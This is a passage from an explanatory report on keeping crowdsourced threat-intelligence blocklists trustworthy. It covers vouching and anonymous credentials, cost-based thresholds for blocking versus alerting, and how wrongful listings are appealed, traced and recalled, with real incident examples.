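Douceur showed that fake accounts can vouch for more fake accounts, but limiting how many newcomers each member may vouch for slows this down. If the limit is two a year, one bad account can become three after a year, nine after two years and 27 after three. All 27 lead back to the same member, so an operator who catches one can examine the others. To avoid this, an attacker would have to get vouches from unconnected members, perhaps by bribing them, stealing their accounts or doing useful work for them first.

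A group that relies on vouching has to trust its members' judgement and protect the record of who vouched for whom. That record reveals professional relationships, which could help a criminal group identify the researchers investigating it. Vouching is also unfair to somebody who has good information but doesn't know any members.

### Credentials that don't reveal a name

An anonymous credential lets a contributor prove that an issuer has checked their identity without showing the database who they are. One way to make such a credential is a blind signature, in which the issuer signs a number without seeing it.

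A toy version uses small numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the seventh power and keeps the exponent, 7, secret. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it, which gives back the original number.

1. A researcher picks a secret token, 5, and a random number, 2, to disguise it. She calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
2. She shows the issuer her passport and sends it the 7. The issuer notes that she has received her credential and signs the number. 7⁷ leaves 28.
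3. She removes the disguise by multiplying by 17, which undoes a multiplication by 2 because 2 × 17 = 34 leaves 1. 28 × 17 = 476, which leaves 14.
4. Later, she connects to the database through Tor and submits the token, 5, and the signature, 14. The database calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is genuine.

The issuer saw 7 and 28, and the database received 5 and 14. Even if they share their records, they can't connect the two pairs, because any other researcher's token could also have been disguised as 7. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits and scramble the token before signing, so that nobody can invent a valid pair. The researcher should also wait before she uses the token, because a new account that appears a minute after her passport check would be easy to link to her.

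If the issuer gives each person one token, and the database accepts each token once, each person can open only one account. The account can build up a trust score under a pseudonym. If the database bans the account, its owner can't get another token. The limit also makes it hard to replace an honest person's lost token, because the issuer can't tell whether that person has already used it.

A pseudonymous account still links all of a person's reports. A more elaborate credential can limit the number of reports, for example to ten a day, without linking them. For each report, the researcher's device calculates a serial number from her secret, the date and a counter from 1 to 10. It also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the device followed this rule but reveals nothing else. The serial numbers of the day's first ten reports look unrelated, but an eleventh report would have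 to repeat one, and the database would reject it. However, the database can't give such a contributor credit for past accuracy, because it doesn't know which reports are hers.

Tran and colleagues suggest that a system such as Nymble, which can block abusive users without identifying them, might let Wikipedia accept edits through Tor. Nymble splits information about the user between two servers. The user first connects directly to one server, which turns the user's IP address into a pseudonym. The user then connects to the other server through Tor, presents the pseudonym and receives a set of tickets for one website, each valid for a short part of the day.

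Every edit comes with a ticket, and a user's tickets look unrelated to one another. If an edit is vandalism, the website sends that edit's ticket back to the server that issued it. The server replies with a key that lets the website recognise the user's later tickets for the rest of the period, typically a day. The website can then refuse those tickets without learning the user's address or which earlier edits were theirs.

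Users must trust the two servers not to combine their records, because together they could connect an address with its activity on the website. An attacker with many IP addresses can get many sets of tickets, and a blocked attacker gets a new set when the period ends. Threat databases would need much longer periods, since it may take weeks to discover a false report. Their operators would probably also want to replace the IP address with a stronger check, such as a passport or a company registration.

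### Buying a credential

None of these methods shows that the person who uses a credential is the one who received it. Most people will never report a threat, so they have little reason not to sell a credential for a threat database. If 50 people each sold theirs for $100, an attacker would have 50 accounts for $5,000. That is more than the roughly $1,500 for 50 rented servers in the CrowdSec example, but a determined competitor could still afford it. A waiting period would add to the cost here too.

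An issuer can make people less willing to sell their credentials by using the same credential for something valuable, such as access to a bank account. It can also store the credential's secret in a phone's security chip, which prevents copying. But a seller can hand over the phone, or keep it and submit whatever reports the attacker pays for. A thief can also do more damage with a credential that opens many services.

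The issuer could secretly create extra credentials, and anonymity would hide the fake contributors along with the honest ones. Publishing the number of people it has checked would help a little, because having more credentials in use than people checked would prove cheating. A government that issues passports could still invent citizens and include them in the count. Face or iris scans can catch people who register twice, but then everyone has to trust the scanning equipment and whoever stores the measurements.

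For threat reports, proving that each person has only one account may also not be enough, because a company with 50 employees could honestly obtain 50 credentials and use them all against a competitor. Each credential could include the holder's employer so that the database can limit each company's influence, but at a small company that might be enough to identify the person. The contributor's device could instead prove that two reports come from different employers without naming either. The issuer would then have to check where people work as well as who they are, and notice when somebody registers 50 companies.

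## Deciding when to act on a report, and undoing mistakes

Even a database that checks its contributors will accept some false reports, because an attacker can buy credentials or build up a good record first. A false entry does no harm until a tool acts on it, so the person who configures the tool has the last chance to prevent harm.

### When to block and when to warn

Suppose an employee tries to open a website and the company's firewall finds its domain in a feed. Blocking a harmless site costs the company *F*, perhaps because an order doesn't go through. Letting a harmful site through costs *M*. If the site is harmful with probability *p*, blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average and letting it through costs *p* × *M*. Blocking is cheaper when

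*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of this rule. If *F* is $1,000 and *M* is $250, the threshold is 1,000/1,250, or 0.8. A site that is 60 per cent likely to be harmful should then get through, because blocking it would cost $400 on average and allowing it would cost $150. If a missed attack cost $9,000, the threshold would be only 0.1. The earlier advice that an AI assistant should decline to answer unless it is 90 per cent sure comes from the same formula, if giving a wrong answer is nine times as bad as withholding a right one.

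The firewall can also let the connection through and alert an analyst. Suppose an alert takes $10 of the analyst's time and prevents 60 per cent of the damage if the site is harmful. Its average cost is then

$10 + 0.4 × $250 × *p*.

An alert is better than doing nothing once *p* exceeds about 0.07, and better than blocking until *p* reaches 0.9. An entry can therefore justify an alert but not a block, and having the option to alert raises the threshold for blocking from 0.8 to 0.9. In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of domains were malicious, three independent reports would raise the probability to 91 per cent, just enough to block, but three copies of one report would leave it at 9 per cent, enough only for an alert.

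In January 2024, feeds from the security company Infoblox listed legitimate domains. Infoblox's *BloxOne Threat Defense Cloud : Antimalware Threat Feeds blocking legitimate domains/ips* (2024) describes the effect on customers who had set their tools to block or redirect matching traffic. Customers who only logged the matches could still have reached those sites.

The rule requires a probability, but most feeds supply a rating. An AbuseIPDB rating depends largely on how many accounts reported an address, so a rating of 80 doesn't mean the address is 80 per cent likely to be malicious. A user could estimate the probability by checking what share of past entries with that rating were right. Elkan recommends a similar test for a common kind of classifier whose probability estimates tend to be too close to 0 or 1.

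An average can still mislead for an unusual target. Suppose 95 per cent of a feed's entries are right, and 1 per cent of all domains are malicious. A listing then raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 19 to 1, which multiplies them by 1,881. If only one long-established hospital domain in 10,000 is malicious, the same listing raises the odds to

1,881/9,999 = 0.19,

a probability of about 16 per cent. Elkan proves how to make this kind of adjustment when the evidence is equally reliable in both groups. An attacker who picks a hospital because a block would hurt it makes the listing less reliable than that, so the true figure would be lower still.

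### Blocks that cost the user almost nothing

Some blocks are safe to automate because *F* is tiny. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory used this idea in a trial with four American states, an Arizona county and a centre that shares threat data among state and local governments. The laboratory's staff asked whether an indicator was probably bad and, separately, whether blocking it could hurt the organisation. Charles Frick, who led the trial, gave the example of a domain that has been active for a week, is on an unexpected host and is setting off alerts. His colleague described the approach as "it's OK to be wrong as long as you're not sorry", according to Route Fifty's *States testing automated, shared threat intelligence cut response time to minutes* (2020).

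If a wrong block costs $10 and a missed attack costs $250, blocking is worthwhile once the chance that a report is right exceeds about 4 per cent, so a single mediocre report is enough. *Enabling Rapid Cyber Response*, a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that the trial cut the average time between spotting an indicator and blocking it from three days to about three minutes. Neither CISA nor Route Fifty gives the number of wrongful blocks.

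The method makes it hard to use a feed to disrupt the organisation that subscribes to it, but it protects the accused much less. A state agency loses nothing by blocking a new online shop that none of its staff use, but if 10,000 organisations reason this way, the shop may lose most of its customers. The domains that Galloway and colleagues registered were also new, and filters blocked several of them within two days.

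### Allowlists

MISP, an open-source platform for exchanging threat indicators, comes with "warning lists" of values that often cause false alarms. These include addresses for Amazon's cloud and the content delivery network Akamai, and the 1,000 most popular websites. CIRCL's *Warning Lists*, a guide from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes a match as a reason to review an entry, not as proof that it is harmless. An organisation can have MISP reject matching entries on arrival, or save some of them with detection switched off so that analysts can still see them. It can also keep matching entries out of the data it exports to its tools.

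If an allowlist clears everything on it, an attacker can exploit it by renting a server from Amazon or putting malware on a free web host. A warning list used this way that matches by hostname also covers subdomains, so an entry for the web host weebly.com would clear every site that strangers create there. Liu and colleagues report that attackers do abuse Weebly. But blocking all of Weebly would also be a mistake, because its subdomains drew 2,125 complaints of wrongful blocking, over 14 times as many as those of any other domain.

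Longer allowlists would not solve this. Five public lists of popular sites together covered only about 38 per cent of the domains in Liu and colleagues' complaints. About half of those domains ranked below the top five million, and lists of one million already contain many malicious sites.

Popular services also depend on domains that few people would recognise. On March 6, 2026, Palo Alto Networks classified one such domain as phishing for three hours and 42 minutes. Computers looking up res.cdn.office.net, which delivers parts of Microsoft Office, are sent on to that domain, so the block may have stopped them from connecting. An allowlist containing only office.net would not have covered the blocked domain, which has a completely different name. Palo Alto Networks' *ADNS/ADNSR* (2026) attributes the classification to several outside feeds that had all labelled the domain malicious. The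 company treated the incident as an error, and nothing suggests an attack, but it did not explain why the feeds were wrong.

### Expiry dates and confidence fields

IP addresses move to new users and owners clean up infected machines, so an old entry can be wrong even if it was once right. *A Decade of Mal-Activity Reporting* (2019) found that 97.7 per cent of reported IP addresses stopped appearing in reports within two weeks, while a minority reappeared, often years later. A blocklist with a short expiry date would unblock the many addresses that were infected only briefly, but it would also repeatedly unblock the few that keep resuming malicious activity.

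An attacker who knows when listings expire can rotate servers to keep operating. If each server works for one day before it is listed, and entries last 14 days, he needs 15 servers to always have one that isn't blocked. With a 60-day expiry he would need 61. A false accuser wants the listing to last, and can renew the report every two weeks, 26 times a year. Longer listings for repeat offenders would hinder the attacker but help the false accuser, unless the database requires new evidence from a different source for each renewal.

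STIX, a widely used format for exchanging threat indicators, has optional fields for an entry's expiry date, the sender's confidence in it from 0 to 100, and whether it has been revoked. Each recipient can decide how much confidence it requires before acting. But the sender fills in the confidence field, and an attacker would enter 100, so recipients should compare the stated confidence with how often that sender has been right.

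### Trial runs and human approval

CrowdSec tests new decision rules in a "shadow mode", where they evaluate real reports but their decisions have no effect. Staff review the results at regular meetings. Such a test might have caught a faulty rule that Palo Alto Networks had to withdraw in May 2026. The rule was supposed to detect device names that carried attacks on D-Link routers, but it also matched ordinary names containing the same strings of characters and blocked customers' legitimate traffic, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Content 9104 Pulled Out* (2026).

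A trial run of a blocking rule produces no complaints because it blocks nobody. Somebody has to check what the rule would have blocked, and even a careful reviewer would miss a rule aimed at a web page that doesn't exist yet.

A person should approve the blocks that would be most expensive if wrong. If wrongly cutting off a hospital would cost $100,000 and missing an attack would cost $250, blocking is worthwhile only when the report is more than 99.75 per cent likely to be correct. Few automatic ratings are that reliable, but an analyst can telephone the hospital to check. The list of targets that need approval has to be short, or an attacker could flood the analysts with reports about those targets.

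### How long a wrongful block lasts

The cost of a false block depends on how long it lasts. If a block costs a clinic $50 an hour, and *M* is again $250, blocking is justified at a probability of 29 per cent when mistakes are corrected within two hours. If a correction takes 20 hours, the threshold is 80 per cent. If it takes 44 days, the cost is $52,800 and the threshold is 99.5 per cent.

On December 30, 2025, the security firm Koi published research that linked the websites of MeetingTV, an online conferencing company, to a Chinese hacking operation. Koi issued a correction 44 days later, on February 12, removing one of the company's domains and stating that it had found no evidence connecting it to the hackers. Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026) reports that by early June, nearly four months after the correction, only some security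 vendors had begun to lower the domain's rating from malicious to medium risk.

Michael Robertson, MeetingTV's chief executive, told Axios there were hundreds of lists and that he often couldn't tell which one a company was using. Most vendors he contacted either didn't reply or indicated that their business customers would expect them to keep blocking. VirusTotal could not have helped, because it can't change the vendors' verdicts and refers complaints back to them, according to Google Threat Intelligence's *False Positive Contacts*.

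MeetingTV is suing Koi and Palo Alto Networks, which bought Koi in April. MeetingTV alleges that an AI system invented the connection, but its court filings contain no direct evidence of this. It does not seem to allege that an outsider planted false information. Koi argues that its research is protected speech and never accused MeetingTV of being the attacker. Koi also points to other possible reasons for the blocks, including an earlier finding by the security company Proofpoint, so its report may not account for all of them. According to Calcalist, MeetingTV, which is seeking compensation, claims severe damage to its revenue and reputation.

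In another case, PhishDestroy, a community blocklist that several browser-security tools and ad blockers use, listed a US government agency's website as one that empties visitors' cryptocurrency wallets. The agency's contractor, TCG, searched the site for malicious code and found none. The scan that PhishDestroy had supplied as evidence showed an ordinary login page. TCG appealed, and PhishDestroy removed the site from the list within 90 minutes. TCG's *Reputational Denial of Service* suggests that a bot or a malicious submission caused the listing, but nobody has established which.

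Two cases are too few to show the usual delay, and there seem to be no published measurements of the time from complaint to removal. Liu and colleagues measured the earlier stage, from a domain's listing to the first complaint. About 10 per cent of complaints arrived within a week, and half arrived within 120 days. Many of the sites belonged to small businesses that really had been hacked and had since cleaned up, so not all of this delay was time taken to notice a mistake.

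While waiting for a correction, a user of the feed can add a local exception to unblock the address. Palo Alto Networks' *Report Advanced IP Defense False Positives* advises customers to do this immediately, then send in the address, the time of the block and the legitimate service hosted there. The exception helps that customer's employees but nobody else who wants to reach the site.

### What an appeal has to prove

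An appeal process that removes innocent sites from a list might also remove malicious ones. TCG describes the approval of its appeal as automatic, so a real wallet thief could perhaps have had an appeal approved too.

At the company Liu and colleagues studied, researchers decide each complaint by hand. They reject it if there is still reliable evidence of harm, such as a phishing page or traffic that comes only from malware. If there is none, they accept the complaint if the user supplies evidence that the site is legitimate or the researchers find some online. They use their judgement in the remaining cases. Users don't have to give a reason for complaining, and about 38 per cent didn't.

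Some of the reasons users did give were poor evidence. Some users pointed out that a site was empty or redirected to Google, but criminals commonly use both tricks to hide a malicious page from investigators. Others said few scanners on VirusTotal had flagged the site. Proof of ownership would be better evidence, but privacy rules now hide many domain owners' names in public registration records.

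A site can be unsafe even if its owner is respectable. Liu and colleagues built a program that searches the web for evidence that a listed domain is legitimate. The program accepts the evidence only if a chain of trusted websites leads back to a government. It found such evidence for 6,571 of 15 million newly detected domains. The company confirmed that 4,338 of these were wrongly listed, but 2,051 belonged to genuine organisations whose sites attackers had broken into. In the other 182 cases the program's evidence was wrong, mainly because its language model had generated false information.

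Liu and colleagues think dishonest appeals are rare, because most complaints come from the security staff of the company's customers. That is plausible, but the 98 per cent acceptance rate doesn't support it, since a complaint from a criminal who fooled the reviewers would also count as accepted.

Spamhaus says that only the internet provider responsible for an address can ask for its removal from the main Spamhaus blocklist, and that the provider has to explain how it solved the problem. The provider risks further listings if it vouches for a spammer. The rule works less well for an honest customer whose provider is slow to respond, and a provider that knowingly serves criminals may lie. Removal is always free, so anyone who offers to arrange it for a fee is running a scam.

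Offenders can also stop long enough to pass a review and then start again. 9to5Google reported that Google found a small number of sites doing this to remove the warnings that its Safe Browsing service shows to visitors. Google now labels such sites repeat offenders and refuses to review them for 30 days. Hacked sites are exempt, which is fair to their owners but gives an offender a reason to claim he was hacked.

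For several of its other lists, Spamhaus removes some entries automatically after the requester explains what was fixed, but it denies automatic removal to addresses and domains that keep getting listed again. In those cases, staff talk to the requester before removing anything, according to Miller's *View, request and manage IP & Domain removals from the Customer Portal* (2022). A rule like this stops offenders from treating removal as routine. In a database that accepts outsiders' reports, however, a false accuser could exploit it by reporting an innocent site again after each removal until the site lost access to automatic removal. To prevent this, the operator would need to count only relistings based on new evidence.

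### Finding everything a bad source contributed

A successful appeal corrects one entry, but the source of that entry may have lied in other reports. Suppose a database lists a domain when its reporters' trust scores add up to more than 5. Four dishonest accounts with scores of 0.9 each report a clinic's domain, and two honest but mistaken reporters with scores of 0.8 each do the same. The total is 5.2, so the database lists the domain.

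Once the operator discovers the four accounts, they can use provenance records to find every other entry the accounts contributed to, and recalculate each decision without them. The clinic's total falls to 1.6, so it comes off the list. The four accounts also reported a server, as did seven honest people with scores of 0.8. Its total without the four accounts is still 5.6, so it stays on the list. Deleting every entry the four accounts contributed to would have removed that server too, which might have been why they reported it.

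The recalculation has to start from the accounts' first false report, because each decision also changed other people's trust scores. Honest people, like the subscriber in the newsletter example, lost trust for disagreeing with the attacker, and their later reports will count for too little until the operator restores it.

This requires the database to keep old reports and record which ones came from the same account, so it works with lasting pseudonyms but not with credentials that prevent reports from being linked to each other.

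### Recalling the copies

Suppose the database removes the clinic at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, and three organisations have been using its list.

The first runs a mail server that looks up each sender as a message arrives. Spamhaus rebuilds its main blocklist every five minutes. If this database does the same, the clinic's mail should get through by about 9:05, or a little later if the server reuses earlier lookup results.

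The second has a firewall that downloads the whole list at midnight, so it keeps blocking the clinic for another 15 hours. A separate list of retracted entries would help, because it would be short enough to fetch every few minutes. abuse.ch announced such a list for all its platforms, starting in February 2025, so that users would no longer have to compare old and new copies.

The third is a security company that adds the database's new entries to its own product, which 500 customers use. It collects only additions, so it doesn't notice when the database removes the clinic. The database has to send it a retraction that identifies the entry. If the company recorded where the entry came from, it can see that no other source supports the entry and delete it that afternoon. Its customers will get the change with their next update. Without that record, an employee might check another list, find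 the clinic there and keep the entry, even though the other list had copied it from the company.

The database should ask the company to confirm the deletion, then look up the clinic in the company's product a day later. MeetingTV has had to do this work itself, without knowing who had copied the accusation.

Criminals can also exploit a fast recall system. An attacker who wins a dishonest appeal, or breaks into the operator's account, could clear his domain in all three places within a day. Recipients can limit the damage by checking that a retraction comes from the database and by replacing the block with an alert for a week or two before they drop the entry.

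If the false entry was a clearance, deleting it restores protection only from then on. Suppose a planted exclusion stopped a rule from raising alerts for ten days. Each user then has to run the original rule over those ten days of logs to find any intruder who got in, which isn't possible for users who have deleted the logs.
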